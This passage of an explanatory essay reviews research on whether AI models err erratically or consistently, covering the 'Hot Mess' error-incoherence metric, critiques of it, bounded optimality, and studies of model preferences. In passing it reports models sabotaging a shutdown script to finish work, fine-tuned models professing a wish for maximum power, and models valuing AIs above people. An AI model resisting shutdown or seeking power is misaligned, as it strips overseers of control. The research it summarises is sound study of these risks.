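Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour than to pursue an unwanted goal consistently. They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake. Their definition of bias includes both how far a model departs, on average, from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. The racing-game agent's error was mostly of the second kind. The researchers believe their own tasks involved little of this error, but they worry that it would come to dominate where the objective is wrong, because the other errors shrink as models improve.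 A capable model's failures could therefore be erratic when measured against its training objective but consistent when measured against what people intended.

### Objections and replies

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by "incoherent". A model that almost never makes a mistake counts as highly incoherent if its few mistakes are scattered, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A commenter adds that skilled players of many games randomise on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock will lose to any opponent who notices the pattern.

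One of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI* agreed that "coherence" was a confusing term and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The paper's conference abstract still uses "incoherence" where the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Another reply in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* defends the paper's main idea, arguing that if a model has high variance and very little bias, any unwanted goal it pursues will at least differ between copies and change over time.

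If a model's errors change from one run to the next, many copies would find it hard to work together towards an unwanted goal. This is less reassuring about a single run, because a model that took up a new goal at the start of each run and pursued it competently to the end would also have high variance. The researcher who conceded the point about terminology also noted that the study didn't measure whether a model's errors are consistent within a run.

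The post also argues that lacking ability is different from having the wrong goal. The smaller networks in the imitation experiment had a lot of bias because they were bad at the task, not because they had a different goal. The reply questions this distinction because a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. It can, but a tendency is not a goal. For example, a cleaning robot that gets stuck on the same carpet every day makes a consistent mistake without having the goal of being on the carpet. Bias is therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal unless the model has shown that it could have done the task.

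Another commenter considers the result on difficulty trivial because models make more mistakes on harder questions. But making more mistakes doesn't by itself raise the share of error that comes from variance. If a model gave the same wrong answer every time it was asked a question, that share would be zero, however many questions it got wrong. The comparison of shorter and longer runs on the same question also counts against this explanation, though it doesn't show that long reasoning causes answers to vary. Some questions may have one wrong answer that a short argument can reach and several that take a long argument, so answers from longer runs would vary more with any model.

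Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that variance rises on hard tasks but argues that this doesn't establish incoherence. Kinne worries more about models that stay consistent while their answers gradually drift from the truth, and founded a company that detects this problem. The formula would count such drift as bias if the right answers were available for comparison, but hospitals and banks often don't have them.

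### How a steadier model can score as less coherent

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with how error-incoherence is calculated. They used Hägele and colleagues' code to score invented answers to a question with three options. A model that was right eight times in nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scored 0.125.

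Graham and colleagues blame the way the logarithmic formula averages answers, but the version that uses squares has a similar problem. Suppose a model is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of p, so the model appears less coherent the more often it is right.

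This can also reverse comparisons between models. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions, and is right 60 per cent of the time on five others. A large model always gets the first five right and is right 80 per cent of the time on the rest. The large model changes its answers less, but its error-incoherence is 0.80, compared with 0.17 for the small model. The small model's consistent mistakes add a lot of bias, so variance makes up a smaller share of its error.

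Graham and colleagues therefore reanalysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two runs disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. The original result may still correctly describe which errors remain in larger models, but it doesn't show that larger models are more erratic.

Graham and colleagues tried to rule out innocent reasons for a model to change its answer. One is that the question is ambiguous. In one experiment they describe, models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, but largely stopped when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Another is that the model may have no preference, so it picks more or less at random. The researchers therefore wrote 175 questions that are clear and have either high stakes or an obvious good answer.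 They asked each one 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the replies into groups that contradict one another. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions.

Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data did much worse. One that had learned to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Asked about goals its developers hadn't intended, it claimed in one run to want maximum power and in another to want to make the world a better place. A model trained on harmless facts that match Hitler's biography was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who *they* were as when they asked who it was. Some of these models had also become worse at arithmetic, but others were inconsistent without getting worse at it. Researchers often use models like these to study misaligned aims,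 but a high rate of alarming answers doesn't show that a model has a misaligned aim if it answers as a would-be tyrant in some runs and a romance writer in others.

### What a limited machine can be excused

A system that is doing the best it can can still give erratic answers. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced *bounded rationality*, a standard for agents with limited information and computing ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example by the statistician Leonard Savage. To satisfy the usual theory of rational choice perfectly, someone who must bet on a distant digit of π would have to calculate it, even when the calculation costs more than the prize and guessing is more sensible.

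Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a more exact standard in 1995, which they called *bounded optimality*. It applies to the program that chooses the outputs, instead of to each output separately. For a machine M in an environment E, the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the expected performance. The best chess program for a small computer will lose some games because the computer can't examine every line of play in time. The program is still bounded optimal if no other program for that computer would do better overall.

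Under this standard, a model can easily count as rational despite its errors, but less often when its errors vary from run to run. If a program chooses at random between two methods of answering, its expected score lies between theirs, so always using the better method would do at least as well. Random choice helps mainly against opponents, during learning, or when a machine can't remember what it has tried. For example, a cleaning robot with no memory that always turns left at a wall may circle in the same corner all day, while one that turns at random will eventually get out.

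The model whose answers vary among B, C and D does worse on that question than a random guess among all four options, which would be right a quarter of the time and need almost no computation. This alone doesn't show that the model is irrational, because bounded optimality depends on a program's performance across its whole environment. A rule of thumb that fails on this question might do very well on many others.

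Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question on 40 per cent of runs and each of three wrong answers on 20 per cent. Running it three times and taking the most common answer, with ties broken at random, uses three times the computation but raises accuracy only to about 45 per cent. A hundred runs would raise it to about 99 per cent. A single run may well be the best use of the machine for a pub quiz, but it would be hard to defend for a medical diagnosis.

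Some of the variation between runs comes from random sampling rather than a limit on computation. The software that runs a language model usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, partly because people who use it for creative writing want variety. Engineers could make it always take the most probable token. DeepSeek-V3 would then probably have given Kalai the same birthday all three times, but it would have been no more likely to be right.

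There is also evidence that some models could do better with almost the same resources. Nguyen and colleagues added a small network that made better decisions about when to answer than the model itself did, so the original program was probably not the best one available. Even if a model is bounded optimal, someone has to supply the performance measure V. If the users supply it, the model serves the intended aim as well as its hardware allows, but may have no aim of its own.

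A change of mind might also excuse inconsistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the axioms of rational choice apply to a person's preferences at one moment, which is why hunger could excuse some of the starlings' reversals. When a chatbot with frozen parameters gets the same question twice, it hasn't changed its mind in between, because both runs start in the same state. The runs can still diverge after the first few random tokens, and each may be consistent from then on.

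### Whether models have stable preferences

Preferences are a better test of whether a model has an aim of its own, because testing them doesn't require a right answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles like the diner's cycle of preferences among lamb, ice cream and coffee. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and in the largest they made up less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

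Forcing a choice may create some of the preferences it seems to reveal. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment on a similar task in which GPT-4o picked a neutral option every time researchers offered one. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made controlled changes to the outcomes. A model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer the first after it is improved, but models often didn't. They conclude that earlier work may have overstated how coherent models' values are, although models did better with time to reason. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also found inconsistency when it tested whether six models' judgments of flights, apartments and hotels fit a single dollar value for each item. Answers about single items persistently disagreed with answers about pairs of offers.

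Inconsistent choices needn't be random, however. Suppose a model has one ranking and its choices are noisy. If it picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that seven openly available models broke this rule by more than noise could explain. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

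Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model draws on several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses each of these on a third of its runs:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose a model uses one of three rankings on each run, chosen at random with equal probability: A-B-C, B-C-A, or C-A-B, from best to worst. Across runs, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These choices form a cycle even though the ranking used in each run is consistent. In moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to about five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. On a task of choosing the funnier joke, the estimate for Gemma 4 31B was about three, so the number can differ between tasks for the same model.

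A model with several rankings fails the consistency test across runs but might pass it within each run. The same could be true of the model that contradicted itself about knuckles. The statistics don't show that any of the rankings exists as a separate part of the network, and Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

Even a single stable ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, and these rankings predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred a model's work for an outcome it had ranked high over its work for one it had ranked low 51.2 per cent of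 the time, which is no better than chance.

Telling the models directly to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time, so they weren't already doing their best. The promise also affected their work, because when the sponsor was to fund something generally harmful, judges preferred that work to work with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. This may reflect training against harmful requests. The rankings may therefore describe how models answer questions about outcomes, but not anything they work towards.

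### Consistent preferences for anything

Even if a model acted on a consistent ranking, the ranking might not be a good one. The axioms of rational choice require preferences to fit together in certain ways, but they don't determine what anyone should prefer. If an agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U, then an agent with the opposite preferences maximises the expected value of −U and satisfies the same axioms. If the first wants to save as many lives as possible, the second wants to save as few as possible, and testing them for consistency can't show which is better.

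Mazeika and colleagues found that some models with coherent preferences valued AIs above people, and some placed negative value on particular individuals' well-being. The model that learned to write insecure code could likewise become more consistent by seeking maximum power in every run. It would then be more dangerous, even though it would pass the consistency test it now fails.
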